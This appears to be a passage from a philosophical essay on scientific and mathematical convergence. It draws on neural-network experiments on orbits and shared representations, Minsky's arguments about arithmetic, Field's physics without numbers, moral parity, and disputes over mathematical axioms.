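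They simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and recorded each planet's position at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the next position from the earlier ones. It predicted positions almost perfectly in solar systems that were not in its training data, with an R² (the share of the variation in the positions that its predictions explained) above 0.9999.

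A network could achieve this by working out the forces or in some other way, and the predictions alone do not show which. Vafa and colleagues therefore devised what they call an inductive bias probe. A learner that has seen only a few examples of something new has to fill in the rest from its own assumptions, so its guesses reveal what it assumes. The probe works as follows:

1. Choose a theory and list what matters according to it. For Newton, these are the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up the "state" of a solar system.
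2. Invent a small task whose answers depend only on the state. For example, the right answer might be twice a planet's mass plus its speed.
3. Train the network briefly on a few examples of the task, and record its guesses about orbits outside those examples.
4. Repeat this with many invented tasks. Vafa and colleagues used 100.
5. For each pair of orbits, check how closely the network's guesses about one match its guesses about the other across all the tasks. Compare the result with that of an "oracle", a learner that receives the true state directly.

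The network often made similar guesses about orbits in very different states, and different guesses about orbits in nearly the same state. If it relied on Newton's state, it would treat orbits in similar states alike, as the oracle does.

Vafa and colleagues also trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law of gravity its predictions implied. They did this for five random samples of solar systems, which they call galaxies. In the table, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them.

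| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

In three of the five, distance makes no difference to gravity at all. The oracle's predictions gave Newton's law every time.

Symbolic regression will find some formula for almost any set of numbers, and here it was fitting the inaccurate force predictions of a network that had not learned a consistent force law. The five formulas therefore shouldn't be treated as alien theories of gravity. They also don't seriously challenge convergence, because they work much worse than Newton's law. The network is like the early brewers in that it converged with astronomers on where the planets will be without having a theory of why.

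A similar result with the board game Othello suggests why this happens. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves until about 90% or more of their top predictions were legal, and then trained one of them further to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The network had kept the information needed to predict moves and lost the rest. Similarly, an inquirer interested only in a planet's next position may have as little use for gravity as Rescher's porpoises have for crystals.

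### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

The failure might also have come from how the network received its data. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler version of the experiment, with one planet orbiting a fixed sun, and found three changes that mattered.

Liu and colleagues first examined how the network represented space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own label, much as a language model has a separate label for each word. At the start of training, the network has no information about which bins are close together, so it has to learn this from data. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned it only roughly, and that its internal representation of a circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clouds. A network with such an inaccurate representation of space cannot calculate the distances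 it needs to find an inverse-square law. Using fewer bins helps, and so does giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

Representing positions as ordinary numbers causes a different problem. The network predicts an orbit one step at a time, using each prediction to make the next, so small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding small random errors to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct them. With both changes, the network predicted orbits better than the best version with bins, but it still did not learn Newtonian mechanics.

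The last change was to limit how far back the network could look. Newton's law needs only two positions. If a planet was at r₀ a moment ago and is at r₁ now, it will next be at approximately

r₂ = r₁ + (r₁ − r₀) + a × (Δt)²

where Δt is the time between observations. The part in brackets continues the planet's motion in a straight line, and a is the acceleration caused by the sun's gravity, which depends only on where the planet is. Earlier positions add nothing. To fit an ellipse, by contrast, it helps to have a long stretch of the orbit.

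Liu and colleagues trained the same type of network on the same orbits, with different limits on how many past steps it could use. They then searched the networks' internal activity for the dimensions of the ellipse, which Kepler would have used, and the forces, which Newton would have used. A network that could look back 100 steps encoded the ellipse's dimensions with an R² of about 0.998 and the forces with an R² of about 0.9. When the limit was two steps, the R² was about 0.999 for the forces and 0.9 for the ellipse. Whether a network encoded Kepler's or Newton's quantities more accurately therefore depended on how far back it could look.

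This striking result needs some qualification. Liu and colleagues knew to try a limit of two steps, and to look for forces, because they already knew Newton's laws. Finding a quantity inside a network also does not prove that the network uses it, as Vafa and colleagues had warned. And the network with the long memory made better predictions, because a curve fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to small errors. Accuracy on these orbits alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the Newtonian network.

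Kepler's and Newton's answers agree here, since Newton's law implies that a single planet around a fixed sun moves in an ellipse. But real planets pull on one another, so their orbits are not exactly elliptical, and Kepler's ellipses don't describe how an apple falls. Human astronomers preferred Newton largely because his law also covered such cases. Liu and colleagues suspect that a Newtonian network would perform better in situations unlike those in its training, though their experiment did not test this.

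Networks may face little pressure to go from predicting patterns to stating laws. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) argue that human physics moved from predicting patterns, as Mayan astronomers did, to laws like Kepler's and then to general principles. The best-known uses of AI in science have moved the other way, from programs that search for equations to networks that forecast the weather or predict the shapes of proteins without stating any law. Shalyt and colleagues attribute this to what people reward, not to a limit on what networks can do.

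### When several networks study the same systems

If more varied evidence pushes inquirers towards the same theory, we should be able to see this happen in neural networks. *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (Fu, Liu and Tegmark, 2025) looks for this effect in a network designed so that researchers can read its theory from its weights.

Their design draws on two ways of doing mechanics that give the same motion and don't start from forces. One uses the Hamiltonian, which for a simple system is its total energy, kinetic plus potential. How the Hamiltonian varies with position and momentum determines how the system moves. The other uses the Lagrangian, which is usually kinetic energy minus potential energy. The system follows a path for which small changes leave the sum of the Lagrangian over time unchanged.

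For each physical system, the network learns a single function of position and velocity, which could turn out to be a Hamiltonian, a Lagrangian or something else. It calculates 172 candidate terms from the function's slopes and curvatures, and predicts the acceleration as a weighted sum of these terms. The weights are the same for every system, so they act as the network's general theory of mechanics. Fu and colleagues treated copies of the network with different random starting weights as different scientists.

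Fu and colleagues started with a mass on a spring, which follows one of the simplest laws in physics. In suitable units, its acceleration is −x, where x is the distance from the resting position. One term would be enough, but the trained network used 42 terms with significant weights. A spring's energy function has the same curvature everywhere, so x multiplied by the curvature, or by the curvature squared, is just another multiple of x. Several such terms can add up to the same law, just as −x can be written as −0.5x − 0.3x − 0.2x. The researchers found that most of the 42 terms did rise and fall together in this way. When they trained 50 networks on the same system, the weights differed greatly between networks, but the underlying patterns mostly matched.

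Fu and colleagues then added a pendulum, a planet under gravity, a spring obeying Einstein's special relativity, and two invented systems. Some networks that had done well on the spring failed on the pendulum, and others failed only when gravity or relativity was added. A few that had failed early recovered when harder systems were added. The surviving theories also became shorter. In one network they followed closely, the number of significant terms for the spring fell from 20 to 6 as they added three more systems. Spreading −x over many terms works for a spring, but most such mixtures give wrong answers for a pendulum.

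More than 90% of the networks trained only on a spring or a pendulum learned a theory resembling a Hamiltonian. After training on gravity and the later systems as well, the networks moved towards a Lagrangian. Fu and colleagues concluded that the Lagrangian was the only accurate description their network could express, and they answered their title's question with a qualified yes.

Much of this agreement comes from the set-up, as Fu and colleagues partly acknowledge. They gave the networks positions and velocities, which a Lagrangian uses directly. A Hamiltonian needs momentum, which is no longer a simple multiple of velocity in the relativistic systems, so it could not have fitted the data well in those coordinates. For this reason, they say the switch is not very surprising. All 172 terms also came from a single function of the same kind as a Hamiltonian or Lagrangian, which left little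 room for a third kind of mechanics. The "scientists" differed only in their random starting weights, so they were much more alike than humans and aliens would be.

The order in which the networks studied the systems also mattered. Networks that began with the spring kept relying heavily on terms containing x, while those that began with the harder systems put more weight on other terms. This is a small, repeatable version of what Cushing thought had happened in quantum mechanics, where an early start helped one theory stay dominant. In the networks, though, the order seems to affect how they express their theories rather than what they predict.

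### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

These experiments involve toy systems, but *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a much more ambitious claim, that networks with different designs, trained on different data for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on a wall. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the networks are gradually learning to represent what casts them. Huh and colleagues link this to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth.

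A network represents each picture or sentence as a long list of numbers. Lists from different networks cannot be compared directly, so Huh and colleagues tested whether the networks represent the same things as similar. They gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision networks and the pictures' captions to language networks. For each captioned picture, they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours were the same in a vision network and a language network. Better language networks shared more neighbours with the vision networks, even though the language networks had learned only from text. Among 78 vision networks, those that could do more tasks were also more similar to one another.

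The agreement was modest, with a highest score of about 0.16 out of 1, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. That is still well above chance, since two unrelated networks compared on about a thousand pictures would share only about one neighbour in a hundred. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. Fewer solutions work well for many tasks than for one, so a network trained on many tasks has fewer available to it. Larger networks can also get closer to the best solution, if there is one. And networks tend toward simple solutions, which should lead them to the same one when several would fit the data.

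Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Suppose networks learn how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance. If every sensor records every event without loss, these figures are the same for a camera, a microphone or a written description, so the networks will learn the same pattern. Huh and colleagues accept that real sensors lose a great deal of information. A photograph, for example, cannot easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks are becoming alike but rejects the Platonic interpretation, partly because assuming perfect sensors already guarantees the agreement that the argument is meant to explain.

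Colour shows how hard the results are to interpret. Networks trained only on text arrange colours much as human vision does, and so does a calculation based on which colours appear near each other in photographs. Huh and colleagues count this as evidence for their hypothesis. But Williams pointed out that colour concepts depend on our eyes. People wrote the texts, and camera makers design sensors to match human colour vision. The two kinds of data may therefore agree about colour partly because they share a source, human colour vision.

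### Correcting for size

Part of the reported convergence was a measurement error. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that common ways of comparing networks give larger networks higher similarity scores even when the networks have nothing in common.

One error in measuring the similarity of two networks comes from their width, which is how many numbers each uses to represent an item. With thousands of numbers per item and only about a thousand items, some patterns will match by chance even if the networks are unrelated. Many measures add these chance matches together, so wider networks get higher scores.

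The other error comes from depth, the number of layers a network has. Researchers usually don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 40 layers each give 1,600. The best of 1,600 chance results tends to be higher than the best of 144.

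Gröger and colleagues correct both errors by randomly shuffling the captions among the pictures, which destroys any real relationship, and repeating the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they know how high a score chance can produce. They count only the part of the real score above that level, rescaled so that a perfect score is still 1. If shuffled data rarely scored above 0.3 and the real data scored 0.4, the corrected score would be (0.4 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.14.

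Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. Measures of overall structure, which use the distances between all the items, had seemed to show strong convergence. For one popular measure of this kind, the correlation between a language network's ability and its similarity to vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, and Gröger and colleagues conclude that the trend had largely disappeared. When similarity was measured by shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. So as networks improve, they become more similar in which items they place closest together, but there is little evidence that the distances between items also match. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

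Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation of why different networks might place the same things near each other but differ on exact distances. Suppose that networks represent a thing by combining its attributes, such as a dog's being furry and four-legged. They may assign a dog mostly the same attributes but weight them differently. A wolf will then be near a dog in every network, because the two share so many attributes, but the distance from a dog to a teapot will vary. Bangachev and colleagues also found that networks' representations are more alike for common words than for rare ones, as one would expect if some of the differences come from too little data.

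### Do the facts explain the agreement?

As with atoms, we can ask whether the networks would have learned something different if the facts had been different. If Liu and colleagues had simulated gravity that weakened with the cube of distance, their short-memory network would presumably have encoded inverse-cube forces. The facts about the orbits therefore explain why it encoded the forces it did. The researchers had programmed these simulated orbits to obey Newton's laws, but what a network learns from accurate observations of real planets should depend on the real orbits in the same way.

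Both networks had the same data, so the data can't explain why the short-memory network encoded forces so precisely while the long-memory one was better at ellipses. That difference came from their architecture, which people designed. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, report something similar for networks that predict what will happen in simulated mazes and pushing tasks. Networks that received their images through transformers mostly grew more alike as they trained, but one that used a ResNet, an older type of image processor, did not. The ResNet version was also worse at most of the tasks, so it may have differed simply because it learned less. Even so, some of the agreement among the others probably comes from their similar makeup, just as people agree about how lemons taste partly because their bodies are similar.

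This does less damage to Williams than it might seem, because Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces are compatible. The dependence on architecture is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to infer, from several networks' agreement, that the networks have found the one true account of something. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, add that similar patterns in two networks do not show what the patterns represent. If the same internal state occurs when a network receives a picture of a dog and when it receives a blurred picture of a horse, we need some reason to say that the state represents dogs and that the horse was a mistake. Landau and Keren think the reason must come from what the state does in the rest of the network, which a comparison of neighbours leaves out. Putnam's problem about what beliefs are about therefore arises for machines too.

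A preference for simplicity is harder to classify. Scientists and networks both tend toward simple theories, which can lead them to the same theory when the data allow several. If the laws of nature are simple, this tendency helps them find the truth. But it would make them agree even if the laws were complicated. Two astronomers with rough data who prefer simple curves will both conclude that Mercury's orbit is a perfect ellipse, and both will be slightly wrong. In physics, better measurements can expose a shared mistake, and when methods differ as much as Perrin's did, a single bias is unlikely to explain all the results. If a preference for simplicity contributed as much to agreement in a subject where nobody could take new measurements, it would be much harder to attribute that agreement to the facts.

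## Counting, and whether every reasoner would arrive at arithmetic

If two people disagree about 17 × 24, they check their working rather than take new measurements. Yet people agree about arithmetic at least as widely as about atoms, and Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, expected aliens to agree with us too. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he gave two reasons for thinking we could talk to any aliens who wanted to talk to us. First, every intelligence has limited time, space and materials, so it needs ways to represent objects, causes and goals. Second, some ideas, above all arithmetic, are so much simpler than anything else that would do the same job that every evolving mind will come across them. He called his arguments "very weak", but he had some experimental evidence for the claim about arithmetic.

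### A search through simple machines

A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape, which is a row of cells with a symbol in each, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The head is always in one of a few "states". For each combination of state and symbol, a rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A Turing machine with the right rules can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can.

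Researchers can therefore explore computations without choosing them in advance, by writing down all the shortest lists of rules and running them. With two states and two symbols, there are four combinations of state and symbol and eight possible instructions for each, which gives 8⁴ = 4,096 machines. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow studied machines of this size in 1961, according to Wolfram Science's *[One-sided] Turing machines*. Of the first few thousand, some simply stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all did the same thing, repeatedly making a string of symbols one symbol longer.

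Here is a machine of that kind:

| State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | right | A |
| A | blank | 1 | left | B |
| B | 1 | 1 | left | B |
| B | blank | blank | right | A |

Suppose the machine starts in state A at the left end of a row of three 1s. It moves right past all three, writes a fourth 1 in the first blank cell, returns to the left end in state B, and starts again. The row grows to five, six and seven 1s, like a tally, although no rule mentions a number.

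Minsky drew from this his "sparseness principle", that if two simple processes give similar results, the results will usually be identical. He reasoned that very few short lists of rules exist, while each can have endless consequences. If we imagine slightly different consequences, probably no short list produces them. A slightly different way of counting would need far more complicated rules, so a mind that tries simple processes first will find ordinary counting many times before it finds an alternative.

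### A number system without 4

Minsky invites readers to invent a number system that is just like ours except that it skips 4. We would count 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, and so on. Adding 2 means moving forward two places, so 2 + 2 = 5, and 5, 7 and 9 are even numbers.

The sum 5 + 5 must now equal 9 rather than 10, unless we let the answer to a sum depend on how we group its parts. Since 5 is 2 + 2, 5 + 5 is 2 + 2 + 2 + 2, and moving on two places at a time takes us from 2 to 5, 7 and then 9. Once we have made every correction of this sort, "5" behaves exactly as 4 used to and "9" as 8 used to, so 5 + 5 = 9 is our own 4 + 4 = 8 with only the names changed.

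Treating two different numbers as the same disrupts arithmetic more. If 139 and 145 are the same number, subtracting 139 from both makes 0 equal to 6, so 4 + 5 equals 3. This is arithmetic on a clock with six hours. It is consistent, and mathematicians use it, but a shepherd counting sheep this way could not tell whether six were missing or none.

Arithmetic is this rigid because two rules determine every sum. Adding 1 to a number gives the next number, and if y is one more than x, then adding y to a number gives one more than adding x to it. Anyone who accepts these rules must conclude that 7 + 8 is 15. Mathematicians disagree about some axioms, especially those for infinite sets, but not about sums like this.

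### A different kind of explanation

Minsky explains agreement about arithmetic by the lack of simple alternatives, just as only a few regular shapes can tile a floor. Numbers can't push things around the way molecules pushed Perrin's grains, but his explanation doesn't require them to. It extends to aliens because they would be searching the same range of simple procedures, whatever they were made of.

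A realist can again call the lack of alternatives a mathematical fact, but on Minsky's explanation we should expect the same agreement whether or not numbers exist. A defender of moral truth can therefore cite arithmetic as an example of respectable agreement reached without causal contact with numbers, but not as an example of agreement that proves realism.

### How sparse are the simple machines?

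Later searches give the sparseness principle mixed support. Stephen Wolfram ran all 4,096 two-state machines under slightly different conventions, in which each machine receives a number x in binary and outputs another. Wolfram Science reports that 17 of them compute x + 1 and none compute x + 2. With three states, 8,934 machines compute x + 1, by 25 different methods, and only 14 compute x + 2. This is encouraging for Minsky because many different methods produce the same operation.

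However, most of the two-state machines shuffle digits in ways that match no familiar mathematical function. Wolfram's *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* describes machines that give the same answers for every input up to 26 but different answers for 27. So simple processes often produce similar but not identical results, and the principle is false as a general claim.

Minsky's claim may still be true of counting. Two of Wolfram's machines do something close to adding 1, in that they add 1 to even numbers and leave odd numbers unchanged. Anyone who tried to count this way would go from 0 to 1 and stay there, so these machines fall outside Minsky's claim, which concerns processes that generate an endless chain of different things.

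Larger machines do a wider range of interesting things, and counting is only one of them. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) worked out the longest time that a two-symbol, five-state machine can run before stopping when it starts on a blank tape. To prove this, they had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines ever stops. They estimate that about 80% end up repeating one pattern as they move along the tape. Others draw fractals, or shapes like bells and double helices. Many count, in base 2, base 3 or even "base Fibonacci", which uses the sequence 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 in place of powers of two. In that base, 17 is written 100101, for 13 + 3 + 1. Nobody designed these machines to count, and the numbers they reach are the same as ours in an odd notation.

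A bigger worry is that all of these are Turing machines. Turing modelled them on a human clerk calculating on squared paper, so they have separate cells and distinct symbols, and they work one step at a time. They therefore contain things to count before the first rule applies. People also decided which of the machines were "interesting". The searches are good evidence that reasoners who handle separate symbols will find arithmetic early, but a reasoner might not start with separate symbols.

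### A mind in the sea

The British mathematician Michael Atiyah thought that even counting comes from experience. In *Did we invent number theory?*, an interview recorded in 1997, he imagines humans as huge blobs of protoplasm floating in a sea, with no individual objects around them. They would have had ideas of volume and pressure, but "counting would not be natural". In another version, he imagines a solitary jellyfish deep in the Pacific. *Atiyah's Jellyfish*, from the University of Otago, replies that the jellyfish could count its own pulses, and that 3² + 4² = 5² would still be true if it never thought of counting.

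*Would aliens understand lambda calculus* (Petricek, 2018) draws on George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez, who argue that people build mathematics out of bodily experience, such as putting objects into piles. A swarm living in the turbulent air of a gas planet might have no experience of one thing being inside another, and so no idea of a set. The thinking ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* knows of no being except itself, so it might have only the number one.

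Minsky had an answer to such cases. He argued that a mind that took in each scene as an undivided whole could not learn from experience, because no two whole scenes are ever the same. The features of a scene with 50 features can be combined in about a quadrillion ways. To learn anything, a creature has to pick out parts that recur, and whatever recurs can be counted. It seems right that whatever recurs can be counted, but the claim that learning requires picking out recurring parts is too quick. Neural networks learn from scenes that are merely similar, without anyone first dividing the scenes into objects for them.

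In *How Inevitable Is the Concept of Numbers?*, Wolfram (2021) goes further than Atiyah. He thinks numbers come from the way observers like us pick out the few regular parts of a mostly irregular world. People run trains every 15 minutes because they can understand a timetable. An AI system that dispatched a separate vehicle for every traveller would need no timetable, and perhaps nothing like numbers. Wolfram concedes that aliens who reached us in a starship would probably see the world in much the way we do, and so might have numbers.

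None of these imaginary minds disagrees with us about arithmetic, just as Rescher's porpoises, who had no theory of crystals, didn't disagree with us about crystals. A real rival to our arithmetic would cover the same ground and give different answers, and Wolfram mentions one system that comes close. The standard axioms of arithmetic are true of the ordinary numbers, but also of "non-standard" systems that contain extra numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. In 1959, however, the American logician Stanley Tennenbaum proved that no computer program could add or multiply in such a system, even one whose members can be put in a list. Aliens could study non-standard numbers, as human logicians do, but they couldn't use them for everyday calculation. This fits Minsky's view that anything resembling arithmetic is either arithmetic itself or hopelessly complicated.

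### Physics without numbers

Even if every reasoner arrives at arithmetic, that doesn't show that numbers exist. The best-known argument that they do is the indispensability argument, which comes from Quine and Putnam:

1. We should believe in whatever our best scientific theories cannot do without.
2. Our best scientific theories cannot do without numbers.
3. So we should believe in numbers.

Newton's law of gravity illustrates the second premise, since it seems hard to state without numbers to multiply and divide. According to the argument, if we believe in molecules because Perrin's results make no sense without them, we should believe in numbers for the same sort of reason.

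In *Science Without Numbers* (1980), the American philosopher Hartry Field showed how to state Newton's theory of gravity without numbers. He replaced quantities with comparisons. For example, instead of assigning the gravitational potential values of 10, 20 and 30 at three points, Field says that the potential at the second point is between the potentials at the other two and differs equally from each. He treats distance the same way, as David Hilbert had done for geometry in 1899. Field then proved that the usual numerical theory matches his once we choose units and a zero point.

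Field also had to explain why numbers are so useful if they don't exist. His answer was that they shorten arguments without adding any new conclusions about the physical world. Suppose a bowl contains two apples, three pears and nothing else. We conclude by addition that it contains five pieces of fruit. We could also reach this conclusion by logic alone, with a longer argument that starts from "there is an apple, and another apple, and no other apples" and a similar statement about the pears. On this view, mathematics can be a reliable tool without being true. Field accepted the consequence that 7 + 8 = 15 is true only within the story of arithmetic, much as it is true in the novels that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street.

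If Field is right, the second premise is false for Newton's theory. This doesn't refute the argument, because Newton's theory is no longer our best. The philosopher David Malament argued in 1982 that there was no obvious way to extend Field's approach to quantum mechanics. Critics also object that Field's physics needs infinitely many points of space and time, arranged just like the numbers he wanted to avoid. Field replied that these points, unlike numbers, are parts of the physical world.

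Field's theory is also the nearest thing we have to the physics of Atiyah's jellyfish, since it starts from continuous quantities and compares them without counting. But if we mark off equal steps along a line, the end points behave like 1, 2, 3 and so on. Field's theory can encode arithmetic in this sort of way, and in 1983 Stewart Shapiro used that fact to raise a technical objection to it. A species that began with pressure and distance, and took physics far enough, would therefore have the materials for arithmetic. It is harder to judge whether the species would notice, and Field's example doesn't help, because he knew the numerical theory before he rewrote it.

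The parity argument is riskier for moral realists than it first appears, because if they say that moral truth is as secure as mathematical truth, they have to address the dispute about whether mathematics is true at all. If they rely on the indispensability argument to settle that dispute, they also need to show that our best explanations require moral facts.

### Treating like cases alike

The best candidate for a moral rule as rigid as arithmetic is probably the rule that we should treat like cases alike. The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick counted a version of it among the few self-evident principles of ethics. He thought that if an act is right for one person and wrong for another, they must differ in some way besides being two different people.

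We can try to make an exception to the rule of treating like cases alike, much as Minsky tried to remove 4 from arithmetic. Suppose a town fines everyone who parks on the pavement except Mrs Hall. If the council can point to no difference between her case and the others, the exemption is arbitrary and breaks the rule. If it says that she is a doctor on call, it is exempting doctors on call and still treating like cases alike. Similarly, Minsky's system without 4 either contradicted itself or turned out to be ordinary arithmetic.

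But the council could say that Mrs Hall is the mayor's cousin. A rule that lets all the mayor's cousins park on the pavement treats them all alike. To object to it, we need the further moral judgment that being related to the mayor is irrelevant to parking. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1961 that the principle gives no definite guidance until somebody specifies which similarities matter.

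The principle of treating like cases alike is compatible with many different codes. Suppose cases differ in only three yes-or-no respects, so there are 2³ = 8 kinds of case. If a code either permits or forbids an act in each kind, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible codes, and all of them satisfy the principle. The two rules for addition, by contrast, allow exactly one answer to every sum.

A preference for simple moral codes would not narrow the choice to one. Ann and Ben work the same hours in a workshop and have $300 to share. Ann made 20 chairs and lives alone, while Ben made 10 and supports three children. Dividing the money by hours gives each of them $150. Dividing it by output gives Ann $200 and Ben $100. Dividing it by the number of people each supports, counting themselves, gives Ann $60 and Ben $240. All three methods are simple and consistent, and people have seriously defended each of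 them. None is simpler than the others by anything like the margin that Minsky thought separated ordinary counting from its nearest rival.

Minsky hoped that some social ideas might be widely shared. He admired Lincos, a language the mathematician Hans Freudenthal designed for messages to aliens, which starts with arithmetic and works up to social behaviour. He also suggested that aliens might understand enough about usefulness and scarcity to trade with us. The pressures that lead animals to evolve cooperation may be another reason to expect shared social ideas. But Minsky expected sparseness to fail once ideas became complicated enough to have many variations, and the question of which similarities matter seems much more complicated than that.

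Aliens may well accept that like cases deserve like treatment, because any creature that applies general rules already does something similar. We could explain that agreement by what following a rule involves, without mentioning moral facts. The aliens could also accept the principle completely and still farm humans for food, if they thought the difference between our species and theirs was relevant, as most humans think the difference between humans and pigs is.

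## The parallel postulate and the continuum hypothesis: disagreement over mathematical axioms

Two simple rules are enough to work out any sum, but most of mathematics needs further assumptions, and mathematicians do not all accept the same ones. Philosophers who contrast mathematics with ethics often overlook this disagreement. In *Mathematical and moral disagreement*, Jonas (2019) quotes the American philosopher Brian Leiter, who sees a "remarkable cross-cultural consensus" about mathematical truths but says that moral philosophers "find no common ground on foundational principles".

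Leiter's contrast conflates agreement on axioms, which mathematicians assume without proof, with agreement on what follows from them. Mathematicians agree almost completely on what follows. The usual axioms are a list of ten principles about sets, or collections, called ZFC after Ernst Zermelo, Abraham Fraenkel and the axiom of choice. Mathematicians can represent numbers, functions and shapes as sets, and so derive nearly all of modern mathematics from this list. Whether these axioms are true is a separate question, which most mathematicians never need to ask.

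In *Intuition and Observation*, the mathematician Avner Ash and Clarke-Doane compare this situation to chess. Players everywhere agree on which moves are legal, but nobody infers that the rules of chess are true. They argue that to find out whether mathematicians agree about mathematical reality, we have to look at the small minority who study the axioms.

### What machines agree with us about

The AI mathematics of 2026 is good evidence that agreement on what follows from axioms extends beyond humans. By July, Anthropic's model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra about rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Near each point, such a rule stretches or shrinks volume by some factor. According to the conjecture, if this factor is the same nonzero number everywhere, another rule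 of the same kind can undo the first. A rule that sends two different points to the same place can't be undone, so anyone can check a proposed counterexample by calculating the factor and then trying the two points. Terence Tao, in "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" (July 2026), noted that this one is extremely quick to verify, though a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

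Longer proofs need more checking. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), AI systems helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out, in November 2026, and a computer verified the proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported the same month that a human proof was emerging while mathematicians were still checking the machine's proof.

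The best-known program for verifying proofs is Lean. Someone writes out a proof in a formal language, and Lean checks that every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. The AI systems that write proofs learned their mathematics from human texts, so they are no more independent of us than the language models that recite Newton's laws. But Lean rejects a faulty proof however well it imitates the style of mathematicians, so when a model's proof passes, the model agrees with us because the conclusion follows from the axioms.

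None of this is evidence about which axioms to choose, because people supplied the axioms, and Lean can check proofs about rival axioms just as well. In 1937 W. V. Quine proposed a set theory called New Foundations, which has a set of everything, while ZFC rules out such a set. Randall Holmes's proof that Quine's theory is consistent was so intricate that few people could follow it, but Holmes and Sky Wilshaw finished checking it in Lean in 2024. The proof shows that Quine's axioms don't contradict one another, but it doesn't show whether there is a set of everything.

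### How geometry came to accept several systems

Mathematicians have faced a choice between axioms before. Around 300 BC, Euclid based his geometry on five postulates, and the fifth, the parallel postulate, was more complicated than the others. Euclid assumed that if a straight line crosses two others, and the inside angles on one side add up to less than 180°, then the two lines will meet on that side if extended far enough. Given his other assumptions, this is equivalent to assuming that through any point not on a line, there is exactly one parallel to that line.

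For two thousand years mathematicians tried to prove the parallel postulate from Euclid's other assumptions. Around 1830 János Bolyai in Hungary and Nikolai Lobachevsky in Russia independently denied it instead and found an apparently coherent geometry. In this geometry, now called hyperbolic, many parallels to a given line pass through any point not on the line, and the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180°.

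In 1868 the Italian mathematician Eugenio Beltrami showed that hyperbolic geometry is consistent if Euclid's is. In one version of his argument, "points" are the points inside a circle, and "lines" are the circle's chords. Given a chord and a point not on it, many chords through that point never meet the first one inside the circle, so the parallel postulate fails. If we also redefine distance so that the edge of the circle is infinitely far away, Euclid's other postulates still hold. Any contradiction in hyperbolic geometry would therefore also be a contradiction about chords in Euclid's geometry.

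Pure mathematicians no longer ask which geometry is true. They had no measurements to settle their disagreement, and they ended it by deciding that neither side had to be wrong, since the parallel postulate is true of Euclidean lines and false of hyperbolic ones. Physicists can still ask which geometry best describes the space we live in, and measurements can help them answer. Since Einstein, their answer has been that matter curves space.

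### The continuum hypothesis

It is much less clear that mathematicians can treat sets the same way. The best-known dispute goes back to 1873, when the German mathematician Georg Cantor discovered that some infinite sets are bigger than others. Two sets have the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. The whole numbers (1, 2, 3, ...) can be paired off with the odd numbers (1, 3, 5, ...) in this way, so there are as many odd numbers as whole numbers.

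The real numbers, which include endless decimals such as pi, cannot be paired one-to-one with the whole numbers. Suppose someone claims to have listed all the reals between 0 and 1, and the list begins 0.5172…, 0.3333…, 0.1415…. We can build a new number by changing the first digit of the first number, the second digit of the second, the third digit of the third, and so on. Adding 1 to each of these digits gives 0.642…, which differs from every number on the list in at least one place. The same method finds a missing number for any list, so no list can contain all the reals.

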